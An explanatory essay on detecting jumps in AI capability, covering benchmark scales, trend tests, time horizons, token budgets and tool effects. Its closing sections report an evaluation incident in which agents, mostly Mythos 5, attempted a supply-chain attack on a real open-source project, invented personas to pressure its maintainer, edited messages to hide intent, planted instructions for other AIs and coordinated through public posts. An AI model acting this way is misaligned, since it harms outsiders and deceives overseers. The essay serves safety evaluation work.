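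Jones and colleagues assumed that the later requests would come from the same source as the test requests. They did not study what happens when the source changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Their method also needs a named behaviour, since otherwise there is no *p* to measure.

For kinds of ability that nobody has named, a tester can use the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians have long used to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the fraction of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once. As an invented example, suppose that testers try 1,000 probes, each of which reveals one kind of ability, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next probe will reveal a new kind is then about

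40 / 1,000 = 4%.

To see why, we can pick one of the 1,000 probes at random and treat it as if it came after the other 999. It reveals something new only if none of the others is of the same kind, which is true of 40 of the 1,000.

The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the missing abilities are or how many there are. The 4% could represent 40 kinds that each turn up once in 1,000 probes, or 40,000 kinds that each turn up once in a million.

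Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a refined version to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model knows. They asked each of several models for 20 theorems, repeated the request 30,000 times, and estimated how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. GPT-4o named 702 valid theorems, fewer than GPT-3.5's 868, but its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 against 1,064. Because each model answered the same prompt every time, the source of the answers stayed the same.

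A search for unknown abilities rarely meets that condition. Testers who get an interesting result tend to try similar probes, so the same kinds of result appear repeatedly and the estimate may be too low. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* found that the estimate was inaccurate for sequences of words in real text, and suggests this was because language is "clumpy" and the draws were not independent. Lu and colleagues' search has the opposite problem, because it is designed to avoid tasks it has already found. About 20% of its proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, but this is not the chance that an ordinary user's next request would reveal something new.

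The estimate can also fail when the users change. Suppose that the 1,000 probes came from customers of the bank's chatbot, and the bank then opens it to professional programmers. If the programmers make 10% of the requests and 60% of theirs reveal kinds that the testers never saw, the overall chance of a new kind rises to

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 60% = 9.6%.

The testers could not have worked out the 60% from the customers' probes, however many they had collected.

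## Telling a jump from ordinary progress

New models usually beat old ones, so a record score alone is not a capability jump. A tester also needs to know how fast scores were already rising and how far individual models normally land from that trend. A single test is a poor guide to either, because nearly every model fails it at first, and soon after models start doing well they score near the maximum.

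### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different papers. In their version, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* (*C_m* − *D_b*)),

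where *C_m* is the model's ability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The discrimination, α_*b*, sets how sharply the score rises around that point. It is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of ability.

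A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues gave one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 and measured everything else against it.

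Two invented benchmarks, both with a discrimination of 2, show why the scale is useful:

| Model's ability | Score on an easy test (difficulty 1) | Score on a hard test (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability rises by one unit in each row. Someone who watched only the easy test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, while the hard test alone would show a leap from 12% to 50%.

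Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year on the common scale, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But a single number can't reflect all of a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A single ability, such as hacking, can therefore jump while the index keeps rising steadily.

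### The slope-ratio test

Ho and colleagues detect a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the best models' scores over time, one before a breakpoint and one after, and dividing the later slope by the earlier. In the real data, they found a break in spring 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio was 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 they had set for an alarm.

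They also tried the test on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If progress accelerates in one period out of five and the test never misses it, then 20% of periods produce a true alarm and 0.8 × 38% ≈ 30% produce a false one, so only about two alarms in five are real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to decide what to investigate, not to settle whether progress has accelerated.

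Anthropic applied it to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company built its own version of the scale from hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and about 300 models, mostly from the public data of the research group Epoch AI. It kept only the Claude models that had beaten all their predecessors, each in its best configuration, which left few points. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it.

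A single high score at the end of a series will produce a wide range like that one. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and the scores are 100, 104, 108, 112, 116, 120 and then 132. The early slope is one point a month. If the breakpoint is the sixth model, the later slope is 3, based on just two scores. If it is the fifth model, the later slope is 2, and if it is the fourth, 1.6. So the ratio of the later slope to the early one is 3, 2 or 1.6, depending on the breakpoint.

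The ratio also cannot distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace. If the next score in the invented series were 136, progress would have returned to its old speed from a higher level, whereas a score of 144 would mean that the faster pace had continued. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know which of the two it was seeing.

Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to check whether the ratio stayed fairly stable. It refitted the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, to get error bars, which were large for Mythos Preview because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. It also recalculated the results as they would have stood at each earlier release, because a test that shows a break at every new model can't distinguish a jump from ordinary progress. Anthropic was least certain about its choice of benchmarks. It used the ones it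 normally tracks, but acknowledged that another reasonable selection could make the model look more or less exceptional.

### Why the line bent

If AI systems are speeding up AI research, later models will arrive sooner and assessments of current ones will go out of date faster. Anthropic had set a threshold for this acceleration, two years of progress in one year, and gave four reasons for thinking the bend in its trend line was not a sign of it.

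The company's most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the gains, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. This evidence was also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details would reveal the company's research, though it told outside reviewers more. The company correctly added that the slope reflects work done with earlier models, so it did not yet show Mythos Preview's own effect on research, but this gives no reassurance about the next model.

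Anthropic's third reason was its estimate that Mythos Preview had less than doubled the pace of overall progress. Its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments. The company thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Finally, it had followed up early claims that the model had made major discoveries and found the contributions smaller than staff had first thought, or different. It acknowledged that this check was somewhat biased because it had followed up only the favourable claims.

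Staff surveys are an unreliable basis for such a calculation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-driven research. METR objected to the report's staff survey partly because the sample was small, because of how the questions were framed, and because METR's earlier research had found that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. METR reviewed an earlier survey, but the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview also came from asking staff.

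Later models have added more data points. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

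So the faster pace seems to have lasted, which makes a single lucky model a less likely explanation. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the rise in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have been right in April about what caused the bend, and the cause may have changed since. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

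Researchers disagree about how productivity turns into progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally to software improvements, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling the rate then takes four times the labour if computing is fixed, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks that doubling overall progress requires software to improve two to three times as fast. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at a labour uplift of about tenfold, close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. If Anthropic's April estimate of 40-fold was right, twelvefold would not be enough. I would not put much weight on either figure, since both depend on assumptions nobody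 has tested well.

### Months ahead of trend

An index of a single dangerous ability is more informative about that ability than a general index is. Epoch AI built one for hacking from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares new models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

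"Months ahead" is the vertical gap between a model and the trend, divided by the trend's monthly slope. Suppose the trend rises by 2 points a month and predicts 140 on the day of a release, and the new model scores 154. Then it is

(154 − 140) / 2 = 7 months ahead.

If the score could be off by 6 points either way, the model is between 4 and 10 months ahead of the trend. If the trend were 3 points a month, the same 14-point gap would put the model less than 5 months ahead, so a model can look less exceptional simply because earlier progress was faster.

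Neither of Epoch AI's intervals includes zero, so both models were probably above the trend. But the intervals overlap, and it was less clear from the first public results which model was stronger. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. According to Epoch AI, some of them were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, which was about level with it, and others were relying on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated. Newer, harder benchmarks then separated the two models.

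Epoch AI could not say whether Mythos Preview was also a jump in finding flaws, because no unsaturated benchmark measured this. Twenty-one organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than in their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to companies searching their software, so some of the increase must reflect how hard people were looking rather than the model's ability. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, the model found one minor flaw.

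Some comparisons in months can be made without a trend line, such as how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that recent open-weight models hacked about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. Governments can use the lag to estimate how soon an ability may spread, but a shorter lag could mean either that open models are improving faster or that closed ones are improving more slowly.

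### Time horizons and doubling times

An index score has no everyday meaning. METR therefore measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Researchers give the model many tasks and fit a curve of the form

chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

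where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and β is the steepness. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. A stricter horizon is shorter. If β is 1 (with natural logarithms), a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes.

The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

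Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers summarise the trend by its doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking tasks, which the UK government also reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The revision raised estimated growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold over one year, and from 8-fold to about 34-fold over two. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend.

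Other researchers have estimated doubling times with different tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an estimate from five hacking benchmarks. Lyptus Research tested models against the work of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's doubling time as about 3.6 months and reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

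| Estimate | Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | About 5 months | About 5.3-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
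| AISI, from METR's results | Mainly software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | Mainly software and AI research | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The two Lyptus figures come from one study and differ only in where the trend starts. A model far above the trend since 2019 might be unremarkable against the trend since 2024, so anyone who announces a jump should say which trend they mean.

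The computing budget matters almost as much. AISI allowed each model only 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models would face the same conditions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the limit to 50 million. The best models' 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models of the past year became about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Long tasks need more tokens, and newer models make better use of them, so a small fixed budget increasingly hides what new models can do. But if testers raise the budget only for the newest model, they can make ordinary progress look like a jump. AISI recommends reporting results over a range of budgets.

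Human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. Timing stronger experts on the longer tasks would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had done so.

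The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon is passing through the 2-to-30-minute range could seem to jump after only a modest gain in ability.

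### When the tests run out

Saturation is now the main obstacle to measuring jumps. On the easy test in the earlier example, a score of 50% with an error of one point locates the model's ability to within about 0.02 units. At 98%, the same error means the ability could be anywhere from roughly 2.7 to 3.3. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum on one exploit benchmark, because the remaining flaws probably can't give an attacker the control the task demands.

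When a test is so hard that nearly every model scores close to zero, it is difficult to estimate from the scores exactly how hard the test is, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

AISI had only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the small token budget. AISI could therefore show that the model was above the trend but not by how much. To address the worry about small numbers, AISI recalculated the trend leaving out one earlier model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no single model created the older trend, but it doesn't rule out that the six tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI.

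METR ran into the same limit. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged METR's collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new collection as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

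A METR researcher responded to critics of these intervals in the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*. They argued that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models together, so the differences between models are generally still significant. This is a good argument for models within the range of the tests, but it is less helpful when the newest model has solved nearly every task, because the tests are missing the tasks that would show its lead. The researcher agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a real problem.

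METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks that can be scored automatically are the easiest to train on and to measure, so a jump on them may not extend to other work, but it could extend to hacking, which is often easy to check automatically.

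### Deciding before the result is known

A breakpoint chosen after looking at the data will usually seem convincing. Ho and colleagues showed how much the date can matter by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before models trained to reason at length arrived. The forecast somewhat underestimated progress over the following year, but they had picked that date because they knew what came next. Nobody could have worked out the later slope from the data available in September 2024.

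Testers can avoid some of this by writing down a forecast, and how large a miss would count as a jump, before they see the new model. One group measured how well models reason without writing out steps, and used results up to April 2026 to predict that the time horizon for such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the group estimated that the model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the test, so the group could only narrow the possible range to between 8 minutes and an hour, but even 8 minutes was more than it had expected for 2028.

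## The same model with new tools, information or uses

A trend line gets a new point only when a developer releases a new model, but a system that people already use can become more dangerous between releases if someone connects it to a browser, pays for it to work longer or gives it a different job. Researchers study this by keeping the model the same, or nearly so, and changing factors like these.

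Such a change can affect a system's ability, opportunity or propensity. If the bank lets its chatbot run code, the chatbot may solve problems it used to get wrong, which is a gain in ability. If the bank connects the chatbot to customers' accounts, the chatbot is no better at anything, but it now has an opportunity to do damage. If the bank starts giving it assignments that last all night, it may begin to break rules that it could always have broken, which is a change in propensity. The distinction matters in practice because disconnecting the accounts would remove the opportunity but leave the chatbot's ability and propensity as they were.

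### Expressing a tool's effect as extra training

The effects of different tools are hard to compare, because ten more points on a mathematics test may be a bigger improvement than ten more points on a general quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to produce the same improvement without the added technique.

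Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation *C*, and the model scores *p*. With a new tool, the same model scores *p*\*. If a model without the tool would need computation *C*′ to score *p*\*, then

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the tool helped as much as five times the training would have.

Davidson and colleagues had to estimate *C*′ from other people's results because they ran no experiments. Often they could get only a lower limit. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

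Elsewhere, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. On one question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and they estimated that it had taken ten times the computation to train. A scaffold called LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler scaffold. Since 39 is 2.6 times 15, this gain is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^2.6, or about 400. The calculation relies on only two models, and they called the estimate very uncertain. For a combination of techniques on a mathematics test, the same assumption gave a multiple of 1.2 million, and they conceded that some of their figures seemed implausibly high.

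The lower limits are more trustworthy. These are some of them, all for models from 2023 or earlier:

| What researchers added | What they tested | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | 1 |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Factual questions | More than 13 | 1 |
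| A memory from which the model retrieves similar text | Predicting text in one collection | More than 43 | Less than 1.1 |
| A scaffold that tries, tests and revises (LATS) | Short programming problems | More than 10 | About 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematical word problems | More than 26 | 200 |

Except for LATS, these additions also needed some extra training, typically less than 1% of the original amount. So the model did change slightly, but at a tiny fraction of the cost of getting the same result by training a bigger model. This worried Davidson and colleagues, because many organisations could afford to add something to GPT-4 even though few could afford to train it.

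The figures are now mostly of historical interest, because developers usually train a model to use tools and reason step by step before they release it. Adding those techniques again would not bring another twentyfold gain. Davidson and colleagues also noted that many techniques work only once a model is large enough, so a gain measured on one model may not hold for its successor.

A compute-equivalent gain can also measure only added ability, so it doesn't work for additions that give a model new opportunities to act. Davidson and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-4 searched the web, wrote code and controlled a laboratory robot to carry out chemical experiments. No amount of training would let GPT-4 move a liquid without the robot, so *C*′ doesn't exist for that part of the system.

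Since other people can add techniques after a release, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which a developer brings in safeguards at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one. Suppose that a test score rises by 15 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and that the developer expects later techniques to bring a gain of 20. Those techniques would be worth

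15 × log₁₀ 20 ≈ 20 points.

If the danger begins at a score of 80, the safeguards should begin at about 60. It is hard to know whether 20 points is the right margin, because researchers often combine techniques, and Davidson and colleagues did not know how much several techniques together could add to a score.

### Scientific software and stray information

In AISI's tests, an Anthropic model with bioinformatics tools matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. This result compares the model with people, not with the same model without tools, so it doesn't show how much the tools contributed. AISI also got past the model's refusals in most cases using publicly available methods, so a developer who adds such tools can't rely on refusals to keep any extra ability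 away from malicious users.

As O'Brien and colleagues noted about their filtered models, a tool can raise a system's score without giving the user much uplift, because the user may be able to operate the tool directly. A trained biologist probably gains little from a model that runs familiar software, but a novice who could not have run that software might gain much more, so the same new tool may call for different conclusions about different users.

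A system can also find information that nobody chose to give it. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its own research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An assessment that lists only the information the developer meant to provide may therefore miss what the system can find for itself.

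### More time to work

Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. According to AISI, this limit made little difference until recently, because models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Newer models can keep making progress for much longer.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of larger token budgets on six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. The tests covered programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual budget. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model summarised it and continued from the summary, a simple form of memory. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In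 half of the attempts, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. McFadyen and colleagues also added earlier results from AISI's hacking tests, which covered an overlapping set of ten models.

The effect of a larger token budget varied widely between subjects. AISI puts the improvement in programming at about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million tokens to 10 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the improvement was about 22% when the budget rose to 5 million. Around 8% of the hacking challenges were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. But on medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

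AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. That would explain the results for hacking, where an agent finds out at once whether its attack program works. Someone who asks a model for a laboratory protocol may have to wait weeks to learn whether it was any good. The large effect on hacking may therefore not carry over to biological weapons, although the medical result is only indirect evidence for this.

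The experiment doesn't show how much the summaries contributed, because every model had them in every attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit again improved results on all five main tests. Telling the model whether its answer was right mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and one of the programming tests, where the model could use this feedback to decide whether to keep looking.

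The longest attempts were in a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It finished the attack three times and completed 22 steps on average. The average was still rising at the 100-million limit, and AISI expected it to rise further with a larger budget. No model in AISI's tests had finished this range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

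This affects how much a run of failures can prove. Suppose the bank's developer ran its 300 failed break-ins with 10 million tokens each, but the attack takes at least 30 million. Then all 300 attempts were bound to fail. The calculation that put the chance of success below 1% would still be correct for attempts of that length, but it wouldn't apply to an attacker with a bigger token budget, and running another 3,000 short attempts wouldn't change that.

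How a tester divides the budget also matters. A tester with 100 million tokens can give the model one long attempt or ten attempts of 10 million each. If a task fits into 10 million tokens and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the ten short attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. If the task needs 30 million tokens in a row, none of them can finish it. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on medical and academic questions, where the model simply writes an answer, and least on tasks where the model has to build on its own earlier work.

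AISI also compared the number of tokens a task needs with the time it takes a person, using the successful attempt with the fewest tokens for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's programming tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly as the human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long should need about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an attack on a whole network is a long task. The relation is loose, though, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

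To get a sense of how much the budget matters, we can compare it with the progress from one model to the next. Raising the limit on AISI's shorter hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon about sevenfold, or by 2.8 doublings. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI had measured with the small budget,

2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months.

A tester who used only 2.5 million tokens would therefore have had to wait about a year for new models to do what existing ones could already do with more tokens. The calculation is rough because AISI's estimate of the doubling time depends on the token budget.

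The small budget in these experiments hid part of what the models could already do. But for a system in use, the budget is one of its affordances, and a customer who raises it gets a system that can do more. As tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford a larger budget.

A bigger budget may help a real attacker less than it helped in the range. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a live network, a longer attack gives defenders more time to notice it.

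### A drug-discovery model put to another use

A system can also become dangerous without new tools or extra time if someone uses it for a different purpose. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that designed candidate medicines and predicted how toxic they would be, so that the company could avoid toxic ones. As an experiment for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers set the software to search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons.

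The researchers had spent years using computers to design medicines, and by their own account this misuse had never occurred to them. But software that predicts toxicity well enough to avoid it can also be used to look for it, so the company's focus on medicines did not limit the software to that use.

In this case the software already had the ability. The company had trained part of it on purpose but had not considered this use. Propensity hardly matters here, because design software of this kind works towards whatever goal its operator sets, whereas a chatbot might have refused the request.

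The experiment is much weaker evidence about opportunity. The researchers made none of the 40,000 molecules, and some that were predicted to be toxic may be harmless or impossible to produce. Anyone using the list would still need a chemist, a laboratory and ingredients that many countries control. By CSIS's proposed standard, the software is dangerous to the extent that it weakens a real constraint. For known agents such as VX, a lack of designs was never the constraint. New molecules might be a greater concern if they could be made from unmonitored ingredients, but a list of predictions can't establish that.

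So 40,000 is a poor measure of the danger. But the case does show that a developer can't rule out a harmful use by describing the beneficial one. An assessment of such software has to consider what it would do if someone reversed its purpose, and who could do that.

### Live internet access in a hacking test

In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI isolated the agents from its own systems but deliberately left them connected to the internet. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block requests for help with hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, both choices were common practice because evaluators want to know the most a model can do.

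On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all runs and isolated the machines. They then reviewed the transcripts and found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. They counted 19 such actions, the first on 25 July.

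Most of these belonged to one sustained effort by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent attempted a supply-chain attack: it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which would have passed the code on to everyone who relied on it. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them.

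The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says that some of the actions had limited effects. It also says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

These agents had not escaped from anything, unlike the models in OpenAI's test that month. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the test. But agents also went beyond the test in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

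The actions were very unevenly spread among the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The only other run with such actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
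| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are unreliable estimates of what the models would do elsewhere, because the prompts were faulty and the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used them. The open internet connection had given the agents an unplanned way to communicate. Even if the runs had been independent, 44 runs without an incident would be compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 7%.

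### Which assumption failed

AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and did not anticipate that they would use it to approach people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The permission stayed the same while AISI tested stronger models, so its assessment of the test environment went out of date. Small token budgets became outdated in the same way, because they were reasonable only while models could make little use of larger ones.

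A second assumption was about how the agents would tend to behave. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people because, it explains, such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models whose training was supposed to make them behave well.

The incident shows that an agent can research its targets, invent identities and keep up a deception over several steps. The maintainer wasn't fooled, so it doesn't show that the agent can complete such an attack. The public could not have repeated it in the same way, because AISI had models without the classifiers.

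It is harder to decide what this shows about propensity, because the agents may have believed that the people were part of the simulation. In August AISI called the evidence on this mixed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then rebuilt the test with simulated people and observed how Mythos 5 reasoned (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

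Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. One objection is that the people in the rebuilt test really were simulated, so the model had reached a true conclusion by bad reasoning. The model's answers to direct questions partly address this, because they suggest that in at least some of these situations it could tell the action would be harmful when asked to consider it. The conclusion was also false in the original test, and a model that decides on poor grounds that nobody is real is dangerous whether or not it is sincere.

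Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar tendency in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 stood out. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

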